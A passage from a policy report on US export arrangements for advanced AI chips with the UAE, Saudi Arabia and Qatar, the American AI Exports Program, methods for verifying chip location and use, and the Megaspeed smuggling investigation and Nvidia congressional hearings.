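| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |

The two Emirati companies thus received about nine months, and must apply again to keep their place if they have not become American companies by April 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that G42 plans to become American, with American investors as its main owners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, currently controls the company. The change would turn the country's leading AI company into one that Washington can command directly, which is close to the opposite of AI sovereignty. The UAE's rulers may accept this because they care more about having the data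 centres, and a share of the profits, than about being able to run them without American permission.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins point out that the rule doesn't specify what an application should contain. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm, but did not put it on the list. No published test explains why G42 is on the list and MGX isn't.

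### What earned the upgrade

BIS justified its greater trust in the UAE by praising the country's export controls and citing Emirati investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. It also wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. According to the report relayed by The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House once the operation began. They cited India as a precedent because it gained trade benefits after becoming a major American defence partner in 2016.

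The Emirati government prefers the first explanation. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the country's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, called the upgrade a recognition of its export controls. Critics doubt this explanation. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said help against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat from California, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", referring to financial ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and Trump. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

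All of these explanations may be partly true, which makes it hard for other governments to learn from the upgrade. Malaysia could copy the UAE's export controls, but it could hardly count on having a chance to help the United States in a war. Schelling's complaint about the Marshall Plan applies here too, since a reward gives little guidance if nobody can tell what it was for. The reason also matters to the UAE, because it can keep a status earned through compliance by continuing to comply, but one granted out of gratitude for wartime help may not last after the grateful officials leave.

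BIS also made the change without inviting public comment, because export rules are exempt from the usual procedure, so a later administration could reverse it just as quickly. BIS estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork, but the gain for now is much larger. The experts behind the Wall Street Journal's report thought access to chips alone could be worth billions of dollars. Most of that value comes from removing the wait for each licence and the risk of refusal.

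### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's arrangement is the hardest of the three to assess. It began on the same tour in May 2025, with announcements of Saudi investment in the United States and chip sales to Humain, an AI company that the kingdom had just created. In November 2025 the two governments signed a partnership on AI, and the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 received an authorisation of the same size. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements under BIS monitoring, but neither government has published the detailed terms.

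Saudi Arabia has remained outside group A:5, so Humain's chips still need licences, while G42 can for now receive them without one. Both countries had promised to invest enormous sums in the United States, and Trump had named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, so something else must have made the difference. It was perhaps the war or the quality of Emirati export controls, but the public record does not show which, if either.

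Qatar's terms are more specific. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November, says the United States has agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal sets requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance continuously. The department linked the deal to the economic partnership, worth at least $1.2 trillion, that Trump and Qatar announced in May 2025.

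This is generous compared with the diffusion rule, under which Qatar's default quota would have been about 50,000 H100s. Qai alone may now get twice as many chips, of more recent designs. The diffusion quota also limited total computing power, so a country that bought faster chips could buy fewer of them. Qatar's announced ceiling limits the number of chips, so it allows more computing power each time Nvidia releases a faster model. That favours Qatar, unless the agreement's definition of an "advanced chip" removes the advantage.

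However, the limit is a maximum, with no announced minimum. The United States promised India all the fuel that Tarapur would need for thirty years. It has promised Qatar only permission to buy up to a certain number of chips for about two years, and Nvidia must still have the chips to sell. This promise is shorter but easier to believe, because it ends a few weeks before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Qatar doesn't need to guess whether the next president will honour the export authorisations, but it can't be sure what will happen when its new data centres need replacement chips.

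American companies will also operate most of the chips. Two-thirds of Qatar's allowance goes to American operators, and eight of the ten companies on the UAE's list are American. The host country gets the buildings, the electricity sales and fast local service, but its ministries will often be customers of an American cloud company that the US government can order to stop serving them.

### The American AI Exports Program

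The Gulf states had to negotiate because American rules already required licences for their chips. *Promoting the Stack*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, as an attempt to apply the same approach more widely. The Commerce Department now calls the program the American SI Exports Program, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

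American companies form a consortium and propose a full-stack package. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) requires the package to cover every layer from hardware to applications. At a public event that IAPS cites, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the reason for this approach is that foreign governments, especially poorer ones, struggle to choose among dozens of American products, while Chinese companies sell complete systems that are easy to understand.

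The conditions on who may supply each part are strict. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, sets them out:

- At least 51 percent of the value of the hardware must be American-made.
- The AI models must come from companies that Americans own and control.
- Companies from China, or under Chinese control, may not take part, and no package may use a Chinese open-weight model such as DeepSeek or Qwen.
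- A foreign "national champion" may lead on hardware or models, but only in its own country and only if the Commerce Department grants an exception. The French company Mistral, for example, could supply the models in a package for France.

Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) summarises the effect as the exclusion of Chinese companies and technologies. This limits a buyer's fallback if the United States cuts it off. The buyer can still run Qwen on other machines, but the package cannot include Chinese models, the one kind that an American cut-off could never affect. The national champion exception would leave a country with a supplier of its own, but that supplier would use American hardware and need the Commerce Department's permission.

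Officials have wide discretion in choosing packages. The Commerce Department consults other departments and asks whether a proposal serves the national interest. GPPi's article objects that the call for proposals contains no clear criteria or scoring, which could allow cronyism. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. Official statements presented this as more than expected, but former Commerce officials told Politico that they had expected far more.

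On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. One belongs to Salesforce, an American business software company (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Its package combines Salesforce's cloud system and data tools with AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. American commercial diplomats will offer the 33 packages to foreign governments from a "menu". A second phase opened to applications on 30 November and lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

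Almost all of the program's formal benefits go to the American exporter. A chosen consortium "may receive one or more" forms of help, including diplomatic support, priority in export control reviews and easier access to federal loans. None of these commits the United States to keep supplying a foreign buyer. A ministry in Nairobi that picks one of the program's packages may get a faster decision on the export licence, but the United States can revoke that licence as easily as any other.

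The loans could matter more to some buyers. IAPS's researchers calculated in 2025 that the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender, had about $100 billion of unused lending authority and that a second agency, the Development Finance Corporation, had $11 billion. They did not expect even all of this money to add much to what American AI companies could raise themselves. But the Export-Import Bank would lose money if the government cut off a customer that was still repaying, so it would have a reason to argue against a cut-off. This is a weaker assurance than Schelling's bond because the bank answers to the same president as the officials who would cut the customer off.

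It isn't clear that the program changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. GPPi's article also raises the opposite worry, that American negotiators could refuse to release the most restricted chips unless a country also bought American products for every other layer. A buyer that agreed would have fewer ways to replace any one layer later, so it would fare worse in a cut-off.

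### A pact suspended over an unrelated quarrel

A technology agreement can stall without anyone breaking its terms, as Britain found in 2025. During President Trump's state visit that September, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. The memorandum made its operation depend on progress on a separate trade deal from May 2025. The United States suspended it in December. Press reports attributed the suspension to American frustration over trade, including Britain's tax on large digital companies and its food safety standards.

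Neither side accused the other of diverting chips or mishandling secrets. The memorandum contained no binding obligations for Britain to enforce, and British negotiators could read its link to trade when they signed. They may have judged that such a close ally would not use that link. The immediate damage was probably modest, because the memorandum mostly covered joint research and common standards, and British companies did not depend on it for chips. But a partner that relied on such a pact for chips would have to watch every other dispute it had with Washington. If Press is right that governments judge each case by its circumstances, countries without a digital tax had little reason to worry.

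### What Chinese terms look like

Chinese AI exports seldom come with a published agreement between governments. The best evidence of the Chinese state's written terms comes from its loans, which have paid for telecommunications networks, railways and power stations. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examines 100 contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. None of the loans was for AI, and the sample may not be typical because it includes only contracts that had become public, mostly from borrowing countries.

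The lenders kept broad discretion. More than nine in ten of the contracts allowed the lender to cancel the loan and demand immediate repayment after a significant change of law or policy in either country. Every contract from the China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations as a default. Nearly three-quarters of all the contracts required the borrower to keep the debt out of collective restructuring with other creditors. All the contracts since 2014 had confidentiality clauses. Contracts with the Export-Import Bank of China usually required arbitration in Beijing for disputes.

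Chinese loans carry few explicit conditions, as Carnegie remarks, in the sense that they rarely demand reform or a break with a rival supplier, but their terms can still be strict. A borrower that quarrelled with Beijing could lose its financing while still owing for the equipment. The borrower does at least have a signed contract and an arbitration clause, which is more than American regulations give a foreign government whose supplier loses a licence.

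Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models as open weights under the Apache licence, a standard American software licence that gives users "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights to copy and run what they have downloaded. These terms are almost the opposite of those in an American export licence. But the Apache licence comes without any warranty, and it does not oblige Alibaba to publish new models or fix faults in existing ones. China's government could also tell Alibaba to stop publishing models.

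| Arrangement | Promise to the partner | Duration | Main conditions | Who checks | Remedy if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | A quota of computing power | To the end of 2027; dropped after four months | Tier, security standards | BIS | None |
| UAE | Chips without licences for listed users | To April 2027 for G42; open-ended for others | Matching investment, aligned security rules | BIS, with an officer in the UAE | None published |
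| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain | Unpublished | Security and reporting | BIS | None published |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips | Through 2028 | Access controls, customer checks | BIS | None published |
| US–UK pact | Cooperation on research and standards | Suspended after three months | Progress on a trade deal | The two governments | None |
| Chinese state loans | Money for equipment | The life of the loan | Repayment, continued relations, secrecy | The lender | Arbitration, often in Beijing |
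| Qwen under the Apache licence | Use of a downloaded model | Perpetual | Keeping copyright notices | No one | The user keeps the copy |

### How much discretion a promise can bear

American officials have good reasons for attaching conditions, and strict conditions can increase the total supply of American chips abroad. Under President Biden, the UAE's ties to China had limited its access to these chips, and without the new security promises it might have received far fewer. IAPS's researchers make a similar point about full-stack packages. If American chips run only American models for agreed purposes, they are much harder to divert, so the United States can sell to riskier countries.

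Reciprocity can also make a promise easier to keep. An American governor whose state gets an Emirati data centre has a reason to defend the deal in Washington. But the timing of the partner's investment matters. Once the UAE has built a data centre in Texas, for example, the United States has it whether or not the next chips go to Abu Dhabi. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain with the countries' usual roles reversed. The UAE would be better protected if it invested in stages, each following a delivery of chips.

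The strongest argument for giving officials some discretion is that no one can list every danger in advance. The older controls covered shipments of chips, so Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia instead. A government that had promised not to change its rules for ten years would have had to break that promise or leave the gap open.

Still, conditions and discretion affect a partner very differently. Qatar can lower its risk by meeting a written condition, such as checking every customer of a data centre. It can do nothing of the kind about the power to revoke a licence because American interests have changed, since that power is just as large after years of perfect compliance. Even a small chance that Washington will use it adds up. In the earlier example, the buyer started paying for a fallback once the chance of a cut-off passed 10 percent. Over five years, a risk of just over 2 percent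 a year is enough to reach that level:

1 − (1 − 0.021)⁵ ≈ 0.10.

At 8 percent a year, the five-year risk is about 34 percent, and this buyer would no longer sign without a fallback. American officials who want partners to give up Chinese equipment are asking them to believe that the annual risk is very low, while keeping a power that makes that hard to believe.

The United States could give up some of this power and still act against diversion. It could keep the right to stop shipments at once when it finds that a partner has passed on chips, but promise a year or two of notice when its own policy changes. The longer notice would give an honest partner time to find another supplier without helping smugglers. The November rule's 90 days for existing data centres is a small step in that direction, though replacing a data centre takes far longer. None of the published American terms distinguishes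 between a partner's breach and a change in American policy.

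## Checking and enforcing the terms: technical studies and the compliance record

A supplier would have to establish that a partner had breached the terms before it could treat the breach differently from a change in its own policy. For AI chips, that means finding out where they are, who is using them and what they are running. Inspectors can already locate chips fairly well. Finding out what they are running is much harder, and partners have good reason to fear some of the devices that might do it.

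### What an inspector needs to know

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a deal on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts about much the same problem, and divides it into checking that the computing a country declares is what the country claims it is and checking that the country isn't hiding additional computing.

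Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Such centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments can watch the supply from the factory onwards.

Both studies assume that the cheating party is a government with a large budget. Most export deals have to guard against smugglers or a cloud company with a dishonest owner, so a method that would fail against Chinese intelligence might still work against them in Johor. Scher and Thiergart list less capable adversaries as a subject for further work.

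Partners could also gain from verification. Baker and colleagues point out that American export controls on whole countries block harmless uses along with military ones. If the United States could check how a buyer used its chips, it could safely sell more of them.

### Counting chips and checking customers

In a physical inspection, the data centre's owner first declares its chips, ideally by serial number. Inspectors compare the list with the chipmaker's sales records, then visit, count the servers and open some to check that the chips are inside. They can also install cameras to see whether anything is removed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if the host let inspectors in. Inspectors can count racks in Abu Dhabi, as David Sacks said, but they also need to look inside, because racks in Indonesia were empty.

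Inspectors don't need to open every server. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers and 50 of them have lost their chips. If an inspector opens 60 at random, the chance of missing the problem is about

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The inspection has roughly a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty server. If only five servers were empty, the chance would be about 26 percent. Sampling is much better at catching large diversions than small ones, which is tolerable if one small diversion does little harm.

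These figures assume that the owner can't prepare for the visit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a non-lawyer's critique of a bill now before the US Congress, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, whereas nuclear inspections can be. Inspectors also see the site's layout and how much equipment it holds. The host reveals less if its own officials count the equipment, but then the supplier has to trust them.

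Cloud operators usually carry out customer checks, which are meant to establish who is using the chips. The operator collects a customer's registration papers, traces its owners up to the ultimate parent company and compares the names with lists of barred companies. It should repeat this when ownership changes. The practice is mature because banks have done similar work for decades. The November 2026 rule on data centres depends on these checks.

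A customer check establishes what the documents show about the account holder, but it is much weaker evidence of who controls the company or uses the account. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police warned the former chief executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role there. Customer checks can also expose the partner, because if the operator has to share its records with Washington, American officials may learn which foreign ministries and companies rent compute, and how much.

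### Measuring distance by delay

A supplier can also check a chip's location without entering the building. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts an upper limit on the distance *d* in kilometres:

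*d* ≤ 300 × *t* ÷ 2.

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Suppose a licence allows a chip to go to Johor, and the trusted server is just across the strait in Singapore. If the chip replies in 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds. The server's owner can rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland without knowing what route the signal took or how long the chip took to produce its answer. In practice, signals run through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and rarely take the shortest path, so the chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres.

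A slow reply is harder to interpret. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 4,500 kilometres away, as far as Shanghai, but a chip in Johor on a congested network might take just as long. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only make a chip look farther away. A second server in another city narrows the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from both servers.

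Strictly speaking, the test locates the key, not the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The test also can't detect remote use. A company in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Johor over the internet without changing the chip's reply time. An advantage for the partner is that the test reveals only a rough location.

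A form of chip location checking is now in commercial use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced wider checks on how customers deploy and access its products. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and judges their location from reply times and technical readings from the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send people to check delivered chips on site.

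That is an improvement on paperwork, though 100,000 chips is only about a ninth of the number the Commerce Department licensed for sale to China in six months. The tool can't locate a chip its owner has disconnected, so it will deter diversion only if Nvidia investigates when a chip goes offline. Nvidia has some leverage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

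### Finding out what the chips are running

One approach resembles a financial audit. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its operator declares what it ran, and the verifier confirms as much of the declaration as possible, for example by rerunning samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the verifier can confirm 95 percent, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run that needs two million. But ten such data centres would together have 3.6 million unexplained chip-hours, so this method becomes less reassuring as techniques for training across several sites improve.

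Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. Producing 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, requires a link of only 40 kilobytes a second. Separate groups would have to exchange far more data to train one large model together. At 40 kilobytes a second, sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take nearly two months. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. Inspectors would have to see the cabling but wouldn't need access to anyone's code.

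Confidential computing, a security feature on recent Nvidia chips, can show that a genuine chip ran an approved program, and it need reveal only a short fingerprint of the software. The chip calculates this fingerprint when the program starts and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier then compares it with the fingerprint of the version that both sides approved. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint. While the program runs, encryption hides the data from the machine's owner. Businesses can use the feature now, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government, and a verifier also has to trust Nvidia's key.

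Baker and colleagues propose six independent layers of verification, so that one layer may catch a cheat who defeats another. One layer consists of security features inside the chip. Two more use devices outside it. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work, and sensors measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on these soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work where employees are loyal or afraid. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

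Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious proposal and would do far more than Nvidia's new tool. Engineers would add a secure processor to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the chip connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, and that owners could fit it to chips they already had.

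Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports that a British government research agency commissioned on the idea, explain how governments could check that nobody had tampered with the devices during manufacture. They would take a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand, and examine it in detail. If someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

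1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 100 compromised devices the chance is only about 10 percent. A secret training run needs many chips, so sampling offers some protection against one, but it offers very little against the theft of a powerful model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough.

| Method | What it can show | What the other side learns | Readiness in late 2026 |
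|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Which chips are present on the day | Site layout, amount of equipment | Usable now |
| Customer checks | The account holder and its declared owners | Possibly the customer list | In use |
| Location by reply time | The greatest possible distance from a server | Rough location | Software in use; hardware needs better security |
| Confidential computing | That a genuine chip ran an approved program | A fingerprint of the program | On sale, but doubtful against a hostile state |
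| Network taps and sensors | Whether activity matches the declared work | A lot, unless the design keeps it confidential | Research |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether a chip has kept to agreed rules, and will | Little, if the design is sound | Research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Whatever staff disclose | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### When a safeguard looks like an off switch

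At present, a dispute with the United States could stop a partner's next delivery of chips, but the partner could keep using the chips it already has. Some hardware guarantees would end that protection. Under an operating licence, for example, a chip would work only while it held a valid permission that somebody has to renew. American officials would like this because a diverted chip would soon stop working. But if the permission lasted 90 days, the United States could also shut down an honest partner's entire data centre within 90 days by declining to renew the permission.

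The enclosure raises a similar concern. In the design Scher and Thiergart describe, it destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A buyer would have to believe that the enclosure could never destroy the chip by mistake or on command.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to calls in the United States for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches and argued that such features would help hackers. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint may have been partly commercial. Still, a government such as India's has no easy way to check what is inside an American processor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they think a subtle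 flaw in physical hardware might be even harder to spot.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the critical parts together and make each other justify every choice. If the countries can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own security processor and every chip could carry both. The processors' outputs would have to match, and the device might lock if they didn't. They mention security costs rising from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price as an example of what buyers might tolerate. Using two processors makes it difficult for one side to secretly falsify a report, but it doesn't obviously solve the off-switch problem, because either side could lock the device by making its own processor disagree.

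Baker and colleagues would be cautious about any check that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. For most export deals, a simpler answer is to let the device report a chip's location without being able to disable the chip. The supplier would still learn about a diversion and could withhold the next shipment, but it could not disable smuggled chips. An American official who expects AI to decide the military balance soon may think that gives up too much. The partner would also need to confirm that the device could only report, so an independent laboratory would have to examine its design and software.

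### Checks that serve the partner

Almost all of these methods are for monitoring the buyer. The buyer also wants to know things such as whether the cloud company can read its files, whether the service would continue through a dispute, and whether the model it is using today is the one it tested last month.

If the data centre is inside the country, the partner knows where its data is, its courts have authority over the building and its officials can go in. But if an American company runs the site from abroad, local hosting alone won't keep the service going. A ministry could test how much the site depends on outside connections by disconnecting it for a day, with the operator's agreement, and seeing what stopped working. Even if everything kept working, the ministry still wouldn't know how long the site could run without updates or new permissions.

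Confidential computing can help the partner here because the encryption hides the partner's data from the company that owns the machines. It can also help the partner test a closed model. The supplier loads the model into the protected part of the chip, the partner loads its test questions, and neither sees the other's material. If the fingerprint of the tested model matches that of the model later in service, the partner knows that the supplier hasn't swapped it. This partly solves the problem that British inspectors had with Huawei, whose products they could examine only as they stood at the time.

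The partner still has to know what to test for. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so a secure test may still be a poor one. A government can start modestly, without special hardware, by keeping a private set of questions about its own laws, languages and public services and testing the model on them every week. With 500 questions and a usual score of 80 percent, a drop of more than about five points would be unlikely to be chance. The result wouldn't show why the model had got worse, but the government would know to ask. It would also need staff who could run the test and understand the answers, and smaller governments could share those staff.

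### Diverted chips and prosecutions

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to extrapolate from known cases and reported sales. The estimate also leaves out remote use of chips.

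Court cases are firmer evidence, though they reveal only the smuggling that investigators have found. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars in total. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, mentions one of the largest cases, in which American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. The courts may reject some of these charges.

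The two departments also announced that monetary penalties in export cases had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all export controls, not just chips. The departments didn't give the underlying amounts, so a few large fines could account for most of the increase. More prosecutions could mean that enforcement has improved, that smuggling has grown, or both.

### The Megaspeed investigation

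The Megaspeed case shows how long enforcement can take even when officials become suspicious early. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Seventeen months later, the two departments were still promising to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

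Singapore's inquiry has also been inconclusive. The Straits Times reports that the police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence. In November 2026 the Home Affairs Ministry said investigations into Megaspeed and six other people were continuing. Megaspeed says it conducts a "legitimate and lawful business". As of that month, neither government had publicly established that the company had diverted any chips.

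The timeline also gives some idea of how much the United States can monitor by itself. Commerce officials noticed the activity, but they needed Nvidia's records to see who had bought what, Singapore's help to enter the premises and, later, Indonesian officials to raid the local subsidiary. A partner government that cooperates like this provides much of the verification. It could also slow an investigation by not helping, so the United States has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

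Some American politicians think the Commerce Department should have done more. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

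The only known American penalty against Megaspeed so far is Nvidia's refusal to sell to it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the committee on 3 December that the refusal followed concerns from inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine some of the boxes, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. A seller can act immediately on an impression that would hardly support a criminal conviction. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself. Chip contracts could do the same, so that a supplier could stop deliveries without first proving where missing chips had gone. An honest operator with a customer's secrets to protect would need some way to object, perhaps by asking for a neutral inspector.

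### Nvidia as seller and inspector

Congress is also examining Nvidia's conduct. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He asked whether companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of lying to the public and investors about diversion, an accusation he denied.

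Huang's account of chip smuggling has changed. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) contrasts this with his acknowledgment on 1 December that he had seen reports of smuggling. Two days later he told the Senate that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His statements about Megaspeed became more cautious over the same two days. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares the written versions. In the first, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In the second, he said only that he had not believed it was doing so, which could remain true even if investigators proved diversion.

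The House committee's Republican majority also reported that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. This is a hostile summary of an interview, and the head of a large company may leave such details to others. Huang told the House committees that his general counsel was responsible for export compliance. But with so many chips allegedly involved, one would expect Megaspeed's inspection problems to have reached the top of the company.

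Huang (2026) said in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them to China or would do so. That standard is weak because a seller can meet it by not looking closely at its buyers. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The effect of these changes will depend mostly on whether the people appointed can stop a profitable sale.

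Nvidia now operates the tracking tool, inspects its customers and earns money from selling to them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia does know its products better than any government agency, and a scandal gives it a strong reason to be careful for a while. Once that caution fades, an outside auditor could help, particularly one that reported to both the US government and the partner's government.

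Politics may also affect how firmly the US government deals with Nvidia. Huang left the company briefly in November, and he told senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was away, Mollman and Feldman report. Vice President JD Vance had offered to let officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. None of this shows that anyone has interfered with an investigation. But under the compliance condition set out earlier, detection deters violations only to the extent that people expect a penalty. They may doubt that the government would severely penalize a company it values so highly.

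### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, which could be inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have a year from enactment to impose it.

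The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and trained physicist who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America notes that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision in late November to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible. On the other side, Sputnik's summary names three firms that wrote to Congress in support of the bill. All three develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

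On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the House's annual defence bill now included the act and two others restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

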